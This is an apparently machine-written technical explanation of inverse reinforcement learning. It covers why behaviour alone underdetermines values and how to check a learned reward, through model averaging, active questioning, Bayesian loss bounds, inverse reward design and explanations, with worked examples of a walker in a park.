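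Long-term plans can make the wrong reward score better than the right one. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks is right on 99 of the 100 days. If it gives the boring task a probability of 0.99 each day, its log-likelihood is 99 ln 0.99 + ln 0.01 = −5.60. A second model has the right goal and gives her action on the last day a probability of 0.99, but is slightly wrong about how she paces herself. If it gives each boring day a probability below about 94.5 per cent, its log-likelihood is lower than −5.60, and with equal numbers of parameters the wrong reward scores better on every criterion. Over ten such projects, the difference in log-likelihood would be ten times as large.

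Better data might separate the two, because someone working towards a goal does the boring task in a particular way. Steinhardt and Evans consider this objection reasonable but point to a discouraging precedent. Linguists describe sentences as trees, yet the most successful models for predicting the next word treated language as a simple sequence. A note introducing the post adds that the worry about short recordings would disappear if the analyst knew what the person would do in every possible situation, which is her entire policy.

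Even knowing a person's entire policy might not be enough to identify their values. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a completely effective treatment became available. A reward function that assigns high reward to smoking correctly predicts Bob's behavior across many hypothetical situations. Most people would still hesitate to say that he values smoking, and wouldn't want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. The alternative explanation is addiction, and people judge between the two using their experience of addiction and of what others care about. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that predicting someone's actions is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning their values.

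They reply that some choices should get more attention than others. If a person thinks for a long time, consults experts or tries out the options first, her decision is more likely to reflect what she values, so predicting choices made after enough reflection might be sufficient. They mention such proposals by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and say that turning these ideas into practical and safe algorithms remains a challenge. For an information criterion, this would mean choosing which demonstrations to fit before choosing any features.

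### Why simplicity doesn't separate values from mistakes

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour won't separate her values from her mistakes. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the policy, π = p(R). For any policy and any reward, some planner connects them, so without assumptions about the planner, behaviour doesn't constrain the reward at all.

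They then construct some absurd pairs that explain any deterministic policy perfectly:

- The person values nothing, and her planner produces π regardless of the reward.
- She receives a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does in each state and 0 otherwise, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She has the negative of that reward, and always takes the action with the lowest.

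Any sensible pair of a planner p and a reward R has an opposite, (−p, −R), in which the person wants exactly the reverse and plans against what they want.

Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Applying the planner in any valid pair to its reward gives π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. The absurd pairs need only π and a few short instructions, so they are close to this minimum. The opposite twin adds only two minus signs to the original pair.

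The last step is to show that a sensible pair is more complicated than the absurd ones. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between cultures and even within themselves, about which behaviour counts as irrational, so choosing a sensible pair requires information that isn't in the behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong call this step a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments. The argument also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, because the sensible pair could have the shortest program in a language designed for that purpose.

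AIC and BIC penalise the number of parameters, k, which is different from program length. This count includes only the numbers that the analyst fits to the data, whereas a complete program would also have to contain the choice rule, the definitions of the features and the model of the park. One can read half of BIC as the approximate length of a message that transmits the weights and then the choices, but the sender and receiver must already agree on everything else. By fixing the choice rule, the analyst rules out most of Mindermann and Armstrong's absurd pairs before applying AIC or BIC.

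If the analyst allows the absurd pairs back in, the criteria can't remove them. Suppose every weight in the walker's reward is reversed, so that she loves long routes and flower beds, and the temperature T is set to −1, so that she tends to pick the worse option. All the choice probabilities stay the same, and so do ln L, k and every score. In the counterpart of the first absurd pair, the walker values nothing and has three habits, one for each kind of choice. Three free probabilities match the proportions of her recorded choices exactly, with ln L = −186.48 and an AIC of 378.95, the same as for the reward with all three features. Adding reward features to the habits can't improve the fit, so the criteria would select an empty reward.

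A realistic model of human error could make this worse. An accurate description of a person as rational behaviour plus noise would need a noise model that predicts, among other things, which considerations she won't have time to think about. That takes a detailed account of how she thinks, which might be as complicated as the brain. The reward would then be a small part of a huge model, and a criterion that scores the whole model would do little to favour a reward that represents her values. A rule of thumb that explains a small part of her behaviour could score just as well in its place. The analyst can restrict the noise model, but the restriction then determines what counts as a value and what counts as an error.

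Mindermann and Armstrong don't think the problem is hopeless. Humans constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. Behaviour alone can't justify those judgements, so people must share what the paper calls normative assumptions, beliefs about what rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One such assumption, already built into maximum entropy IRL, is that the demonstrator is more likely to choose better options. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few modest assumptions and plenty of data will be enough to infer the rest.

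One candidate is to require the reward to predict behaviour without help from the planner, and to penalise complicated rewards more than complicated planners. This rules out the empty reward and the opposite twins. It also penalises a reward that lists what the person does in every state, if that list is long. It would not help with Bob, though, because a reward for smoking is simple and predicts what he does.

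Another approach is to learn how people err on tasks where their goal is known. If the observer offers the walker a prize for finding the shortest route and she still avoids bends, she is misjudging length, and the planner can include that mistake from then on. Hong and colleagues cite mixed results for such methods. One group tried to learn general biases from behaviour on similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Another found that a biased demonstrator can reveal more about the reward than an optimal one if the type of irrationality is known.

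### How accurate must the human model be?

Every model of human behaviour is wrong to some degree, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause small or large errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues prove one result in each direction. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

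With continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a reward error more than half the largest possible. This holds even if the divergence is small in every state and every recorded action is the demonstrator's most likely one. However, the proof relies on a contrived demonstrator that alters the real policy at exactly the recorded actions and almost nowhere else, so actions very close to the recorded ones remain unlikely. People's biases presumably don't depend on which of their actions were recorded.

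Suppose the real and assumed policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, which means that the log-probability of each action curves downwards by at least some amount c as the parameters change. Then the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the average divergence between the policies. Hong and colleagues explain the condition with ice cream flavours. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, increasing the reward for chocolate should never make her switch to vanilla.

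Because the bound applies to the squared error, cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the bound on the error in the weights. For a choice between two routes that differ by one unit of a feature, c is about 0.16 if the weight lies between −1.386 and 1.386. An average divergence of 0.01 would then allow a typical error of about 0.35. That is a quarter of the walker's weight on length but most of her weight on flower beds, so a human model good enough to recover strong preferences may still lead to large errors in the weak ones.

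Hong and colleagues tested the relationship on simulated demonstrators who underestimated randomness, were short-sighted or were still learning the task. They also collected data from ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then mixed it in different proportions with a near-optimal policy to create human models of varying accuracy. In all these tests, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the human model improved, and no small error in the model led to a disastrous reward.

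These results are encouraging for estimating weights, but they don't cover the choice of features. The theory assumes that the data identify the true reward. Each experiment estimated a single number, such as the value of reaching a goal or the position of the landing pad, so there was no feature to omit and no false candidate that could fit the players' mistakes. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem that violates log-concavity, and warn that relying on their bound when this condition fails could lead to a catastrophically wrong reward without anyone noticing. Skalse's thesis takes the theory further by giving necessary and sufficient conditions for how far a demonstrator can depart from each standard behavioural model before inferences about the reward become faulty.

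## Checking a selected reward before an agent optimises it

An analyst can catch some of these errors before an agent acts on the reward. The easiest check uses scores the analyst already has. The others need new choices from the demonstrator, a more cautious planner, or a conversation.

### Keep the near-ties

BIC selected length as the only feature for the walker, and an agent with that reward takes the shortcut across five flower beds. An agent with the second-ranked reward, which scored only 1.68 points worse, avoids the shortcut. Keeping only the top-ranked feature set is risky when sets with similar scores lead to opposite actions.

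Akaike weights show how close the eight feature sets are in relative support. They are the relative likelihoods, exp(−Δ/2), rescaled to add up to 1 over all eight sets. Each Akaike weight applies to a whole feature set, whereas a reward weight applies to a single feature. Burnham and Anderson interpret a set's Akaike weight as the evidence that it is the best predictor among the candidates. If all the sets were equally plausible beforehand, using BIC differences for Δ instead gives the approximate probability of each set.

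| Feature set | Akaike weight | BIC weight (n = 300) | Change in reward from taking the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, flower bed | 0.51 | 0.28 | −1.89 |
| All three | 0.22 | 0.02 | −1.89 |
| Length | 0.18 | 0.65 | +0.14 |
| Length, fence | 0.08 | 0.05 | +0.14 |

The four sets without length have almost no weight. To average the rewards, the analyst multiplies each reward weight by the combined Akaike weight of the sets that include the feature. The flower-bed weight becomes −0.405 × 0.734 = −0.298. The shortcut then changes the averaged reward by 0.139 − 5 × 0.298 = −1.35, so the agent refuses it. Averaging with BIC weights shrinks the flower-bed weight to −0.122, but the shortcut still lowers the averaged reward by 0.47. The agent would accept the shortcut only if the sets with the flower bed had a combined weight below about 7 per cent.

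Averaging also partly keeps every useless feature. In this example, a feature that doesn't improve the fit at all still gets a combined Akaike weight of 0.27, and the fence gets 0.31. The fence's averaged reward weight is 0.037, so an agent would walk one extra unit to pass 38 painted fences.

Averaging the candidates cannot add a feature that they all lack. All eight sets give crossing ice a weight of zero, so averaging them does nothing to keep an agent off the frozen pond.

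The other danger is averaging weights on different scales. Suppose the program fitted the length-only set at a temperature of 10 and the other sets at a temperature of 1. The length-only weight would be −13.86 instead of −1.386, with the same predictions and the same BIC. The averaged length weight would become −9.54, and the agent would now take the shortcut for a gain of 0.34. Before averaging, the analyst should check that all candidates use the same temperature and units.

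Averaging also doesn't make the agent cautious. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out that maximising expected reward over several possible rewards is the same as planning with their mean weights, so the agent treats the mean weight of −0.298 as if it were certain. If the candidate rewards differ on a route that matters, it is better to find out which is right.

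### Ask about the choices on which they disagree

Held-out walks from the same park mostly repeat the old choices, so they rarely distinguish between the leading candidate rewards. The observer can test the candidates better by finding a choice where their predictions differ and asking the walker to make that choice.

Expected information gain measures how useful a question is likely to be. For a question ξ, such as a choice between two routes or a walk from a new starting point, it is

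EIG(ξ) = average of [ln p(τ | r, ξ) − ln p(τ | ξ)],

where r is a reward drawn from those still plausible, τ is the behaviour it would produce, and p(τ | ξ) is the probability of that behaviour averaged over all the plausible rewards. The gain is zero if every plausible reward makes the same prediction. Suppose that length alone and length with the flower bed are equally plausible.

| Question for the walker | Prediction, length alone | Prediction, length and flower bed | Expected information gain |
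|---|---|---|---|
| Does she take a route that is one unit shorter? | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Does she avoid one flower bed? | 50% | 60% | 0.005 |
| Does she refuse the five-bed shortcut? | 47% | 87% | 0.096 |

One question about the shortcut provides about as much evidence as 19 of the old flower-bed choices. If she refused the shortcut five times in a row, BIC's odds would move from 2.3 to 1 against the flower-bed feature to almost 10 to 1 in favour. Her answers would also test the assumption that five beds are five times as bad as one.

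A reward fails differently when one of its features is a proxy for another. In a park where the gravel paths are sunny, a reward with gravel instead of shade predicts that the walker who likes shade will take the gravel route about 14 times in 20, but she would take it about six times. The analyst should then add the new choices to the old ones and refit every candidate. If none of them predicts the new choices, the list of features is probably missing something, and adjusting the weights won't fix it.

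Researchers call this way of collecting demonstrations active IRL. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) present a method that can choose the entire environment for a demonstration, including how actions lead to new states, although their experiments varied only the starting point. They estimate the information gain by drawing rewards from the current distribution, simulating the demonstrator under each, and averaging the difference in log-probabilities. In two kinds of simulated grid, this reduced uncertainty about the reward faster than choosing starting points at random. A whole trajectory was more informative than one isolated action, but less informative than the same number of isolated actions, each chosen separately. If interrupting the demonstrator is easy, many short requests may be better than a few long demonstrations.

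An earlier method that requested demonstrations where the demonstrator's next action was hardest to predict sometimes learned nothing. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on a grid with a "jail" square that the agent can never leave. All actions there are equally good, so the demonstrator's choice is as unpredictable as possible, and the method kept requesting demonstrations from the jail. In the park, this would be like repeatedly offering the walker two identical paths. Two methods based on information gain learned an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 versions of the grid.

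One of these two methods chooses questions to learn about the reward itself, while the other, PAC-EIG, chooses them to learn about regret, which is how much reward the agent's policy loses compared with the best possible policy. If the agent already knows that one path is worse than another, PAC-EIG doesn't choose questions about how much worse. In a 10 × 10 grid with two possible starting points, a version of PAC-EIG that concentrates on the squares the agent is likely to visit had reached zero regret by the 50th question, and gave at least a 90 per cent probability that the regret was below 0.1. If the reward will be used in another park, learning about the reward itself is probably safer, because a difference that doesn't matter in this park may matter there.

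Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the expected number of questions PAC-EIG needs, the first such guarantee for active IRL with imperfect demonstrators. The limit is extremely loose. With 100 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a fairly rational demonstrator (β = 4), it is more than a trillion questions for the standard of reliability just described. The experiments also used simulated demonstrators, and the program knew how random their choices were. Someone observing a real walker would not know this.

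Questions chosen by information gain can only distinguish between rewards that the analyst considers possible. If every candidate reward gives ice a weight of zero, a question about ice has no expected gain. If the analyst treats that weight as unknown, the question becomes one of the most informative available.

### Plan with the uncertainty that remains

Bayesian IRL represents unknown weights with a probability distribution. The analyst chooses a prior for the weights, multiplies it by the likelihood of the demonstrations, and rescales the result to obtain a posterior. For the flower bed, a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives a posterior with mean −0.39 and standard deviation 0.20. For ice, which never appeared in the recordings, the posterior is the same as the prior, whereas leaving ice out of the reward treats its weight as certain to be zero.

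The posterior rarely has a simple formula, so programs draw samples from it. The original algorithm proposes a reward, solves the whole planning problem to find the Q-values, and then computes the likelihood, often thousands of times. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the order. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes the Q-values first and recovers the reward from

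r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′),

where π is the policy that the Q-values imply. This needs only sums and no planning. It also makes it easy to calculate how the posterior changes with the Q-values, which helps the sampler find good proposals.

With samples from the posterior, the analyst can estimate how badly a plan might turn out. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute a plan's loss under each sampled reward, which is the value of the best possible plan minus the value of this one. They then sort the losses and take a high percentile, known as the value at risk. Because the number of samples is limited, they choose a loss slightly above that percentile. For the 95th percentile of 1,000 losses, at 95 per cent confidence, they use the 961st smallest instead of the 950th.

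For the walker, if the length weight is fixed at its fitted value, the 95th percentile of the loss is 3.45 for taking the shortcut and zero for refusing it. Allowing for dependence between her choices widens the posterior and raises these figures to 4.2 and 0.8. Refusing is still much safer, and the analyst can conclude this without deciding whether the flower bed belongs in the feature set.

Brown and Niekum tested the bounds on 200 random grids. With one demonstration, the 95th-percentile bound exceeded the true loss by 0.94 on average. An older theoretical bound would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight. They also used their bound to rank three driving policies after one demonstration of safe driving, and compared it with a bound that assumes the worst possible reward, however unlikely.

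| Policy | Collisions | Worst-reward bound on loss | 95th-percentile bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-reward bound ranked the safe policy last because it compares how often each feature occurs. The safe driver's preference for one lane made its feature frequencies differ more from the demonstration's than the other drivers' collisions did. The posterior reflected what the demonstrator did when a collision was possible.

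These bounds depend on how rational the analyst assumes the demonstrator to be. When the simulated demonstrator acted at random a fifth of the time but the calculation assumed near-perfect choices, the bounds were often too low. An analyst can check for this by recalculating the bound with lower assumed rationality. If the bound rises sharply, the agent needs more demonstrations before it acts. The bound also covers only rewards that use the listed features, so it doesn't account for any feature the analyst left out.

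Inverse reward design applies similar reasoning to rewards that a person has written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a written reward as evidence about what its designer wanted in the environments she had in mind. If w̃ are the weights she wrote and w* the ones she really holds, they assume that

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment),

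where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Weights that would produce the same behaviour in training are therefore equally likely under a uniform prior. In practice, the robot can work out what the written reward would make it do in the training environment, pretend it has seen β demonstrations of that behaviour, and run maximum entropy IRL on them.

The same reasoning suits a reward that AIC or BIC has selected, because it too is reliable only in the environment it came from. The analyst already has real demonstrations and can compute the posterior directly, provided that features such as ice stay in the model. The planning method then matters most. The agent draws a set of rewards from the posterior and chooses the route that does best under whichever of them is least favourable to it:

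best route = the τ that maximises min over sampled w of w·φ(τ).

Suppose the agent draws 100 weights for crossing ice from the normal prior. The lowest will typically be about −2.5, and an agent planning with that weight crosses the ice only if doing so saves more than 1.8 units of length. An agent planning with the average would cross to save any distance. How cautious the agent is depends partly on the number of samples. With 10,000, the lowest weight would be about −3.9, and crossing would have to save more than 2.8 units.

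Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot has to reach a target. The designer's map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, but 5 per cent of the test map was lava, which she had forgotten. In one version, the robot had a lava feature that was never active during training. In another, it had two sensors that agreed during training, but lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into the lava, while the cautious robot using their method mostly avoided it.

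Two harder versions had no lava feature, and the robot received 50 raw measurements whose averages depended on the terrain. When the designer's reward was a weighted sum of these measurements, the cautious robot did about as well as in the simple versions. When the reward instead used the output of a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets, every method did much worse, partly because the classifier labelled some lava as the target. So an analyst can protect an agent against a hazard that nobody named, as long as some measurement detects the hazard and the analyst keeps that measurement during feature selection.

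Unlike ordinary planning, worst-case planning can change its choice when a feature is shifted by a constant. Suppose the possible weights on crossing ice are −2 and 2, and the detour around the pond is one unit longer, which lowers its reward by 1.386. If the feature is 1 on the ice and 0 on the detour, the worst cases are −2 for the ice and −1.386 for the detour, so the agent takes the detour. Subtracting 1 from the feature everywhere doesn't change which route is better under either weight, but the worst cases become 0 for the ice and −3.386 for the detour, so the agent crosses the ice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by shifting the features so that their averages in the training environment were zero. In the park, nobody crossed ice, so the feature's average is already zero and the agent takes the detour.

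An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid good things too. In Lavaland, it would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava, and in a new park it might refuse to cross a sound footbridge. According to the paper, asking the designer follow-up questions will probably be the key to solving this.

### Show the demonstrator the reward

The walker knows about thin ice even if her recorded walks don't show it. An analyst can show her the features, their weights and some routes the agent would choose, then ask what is missing. Pictures of routes are probably easier to judge than numbers such as −0.405. If she objects to a route, her reason may suggest a new candidate feature.

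Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, turn part of this conversation into an algorithm called REVEALE. Their example is a car that learns from recordings of a driver who always stops for people walking dogs. The recordings fit a reward for stopping for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for anything on the road, including a plastic bag. The driver wants the car to stop for people or dogs. If the car learns to stop only for people with dogs, it might run over a dog that is out alone.

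In a verification test, the driver asks the program to explain its reward in a particular situation. The program reports the reward and how much each feature contributed to it. A low contribution from "dog" reveals the problem even though no recording contains a dog by itself. If the driver rejects the explanation, the program shows two explanations from other rewards that fit the recordings, and she chooses the one closer to what she meant. The program then updates its probabilities and tries again.

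When a reward is a weighted sum of features, one kind of explanation is the list of weights. Mahmud and colleagues show that each comparison of two randomly generated lists halves the range of possible rewards on average, so about seven comparisons remove 99 per cent of it. This assumes that the person answers reliably and judges similarity between lists the same way the program does.

REVEALE was tested on five small simulated tasks, some with features that always occurred together in the demonstrations. Without explanations, accuracy in new situations stopped improving after 128 demonstrations for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural networks, because further demonstrations contained nothing new. Adding feedback on explanations improved accuracy in every task. The form of the explanation mattered, because one that showed only the size of each contribution revealed that lava was important,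 but not whether it was good or bad. The feedback appears to have come from a program, so the results don't show how well people can judge such explanations.

The observer can also ask the walker which of two drawn routes she prefers, even if one would be too dangerous to demonstrate, such as a route across thin ice. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement*, combine such comparisons with demonstrations. For each named value, such as efficiency or sustainability, people rate how much better one trajectory serves that value than another, and a neural network learns a reward for the value from their ratings. Maximum entropy IRL then learns from a person's behaviour how much weight she gives each value.

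In their example, a city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability rates the city route at −5.6 and the highway at −5.4. She takes the highway, although it is worse on efficiency, which she cares about more. An observer who inferred her values from this one trip could easily conclude that she cares more about sustainability.

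Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated firefighters and on drivers in part of Shanghai's road network. The firefighters balanced professional caution against saving people at any cost, and the method recovered their weights to within about 0.002. For the drivers, the learned reward reproduced the routes perfectly but sometimes had the wrong weights. One simulated driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the method returned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fuel use and travel time rise and fall together on these roads, so different weights can produce the same routes.

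The tests were also easier than real use, because the weight-learning step had the simulated agents' exact policies instead of a sample of trips. The main limitation is that somebody has to list the values before learning starts. The comparisons can show what "sustainability" means to people, but they can't add safety to the list if nobody thought of it. Asking the walker an open question, such as "What would make you turn back?", may improve the feature list more than another round of ratings.

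### What a reviewer should ask to see

Before approving the reward, a reviewer should ask for:

- every feature set within about 10 AIC points of the best, and the planned routes on which these sets disagree;
- the temperature and units behind any averaged weights;
- the features that never varied in the recordings, and how the agent will treat each one;
- predictions for new choices, dated before the demonstrator made them, next to what she did;
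- the prior and the assumed rationality, with the loss bound recalculated for a less rational demonstrator;
- for worst-case planning, the number of sampled rewards and the situation that counts as zero;
- the routes and explanations the demonstrator rejected, her reasons, and what the analyst changed in response.
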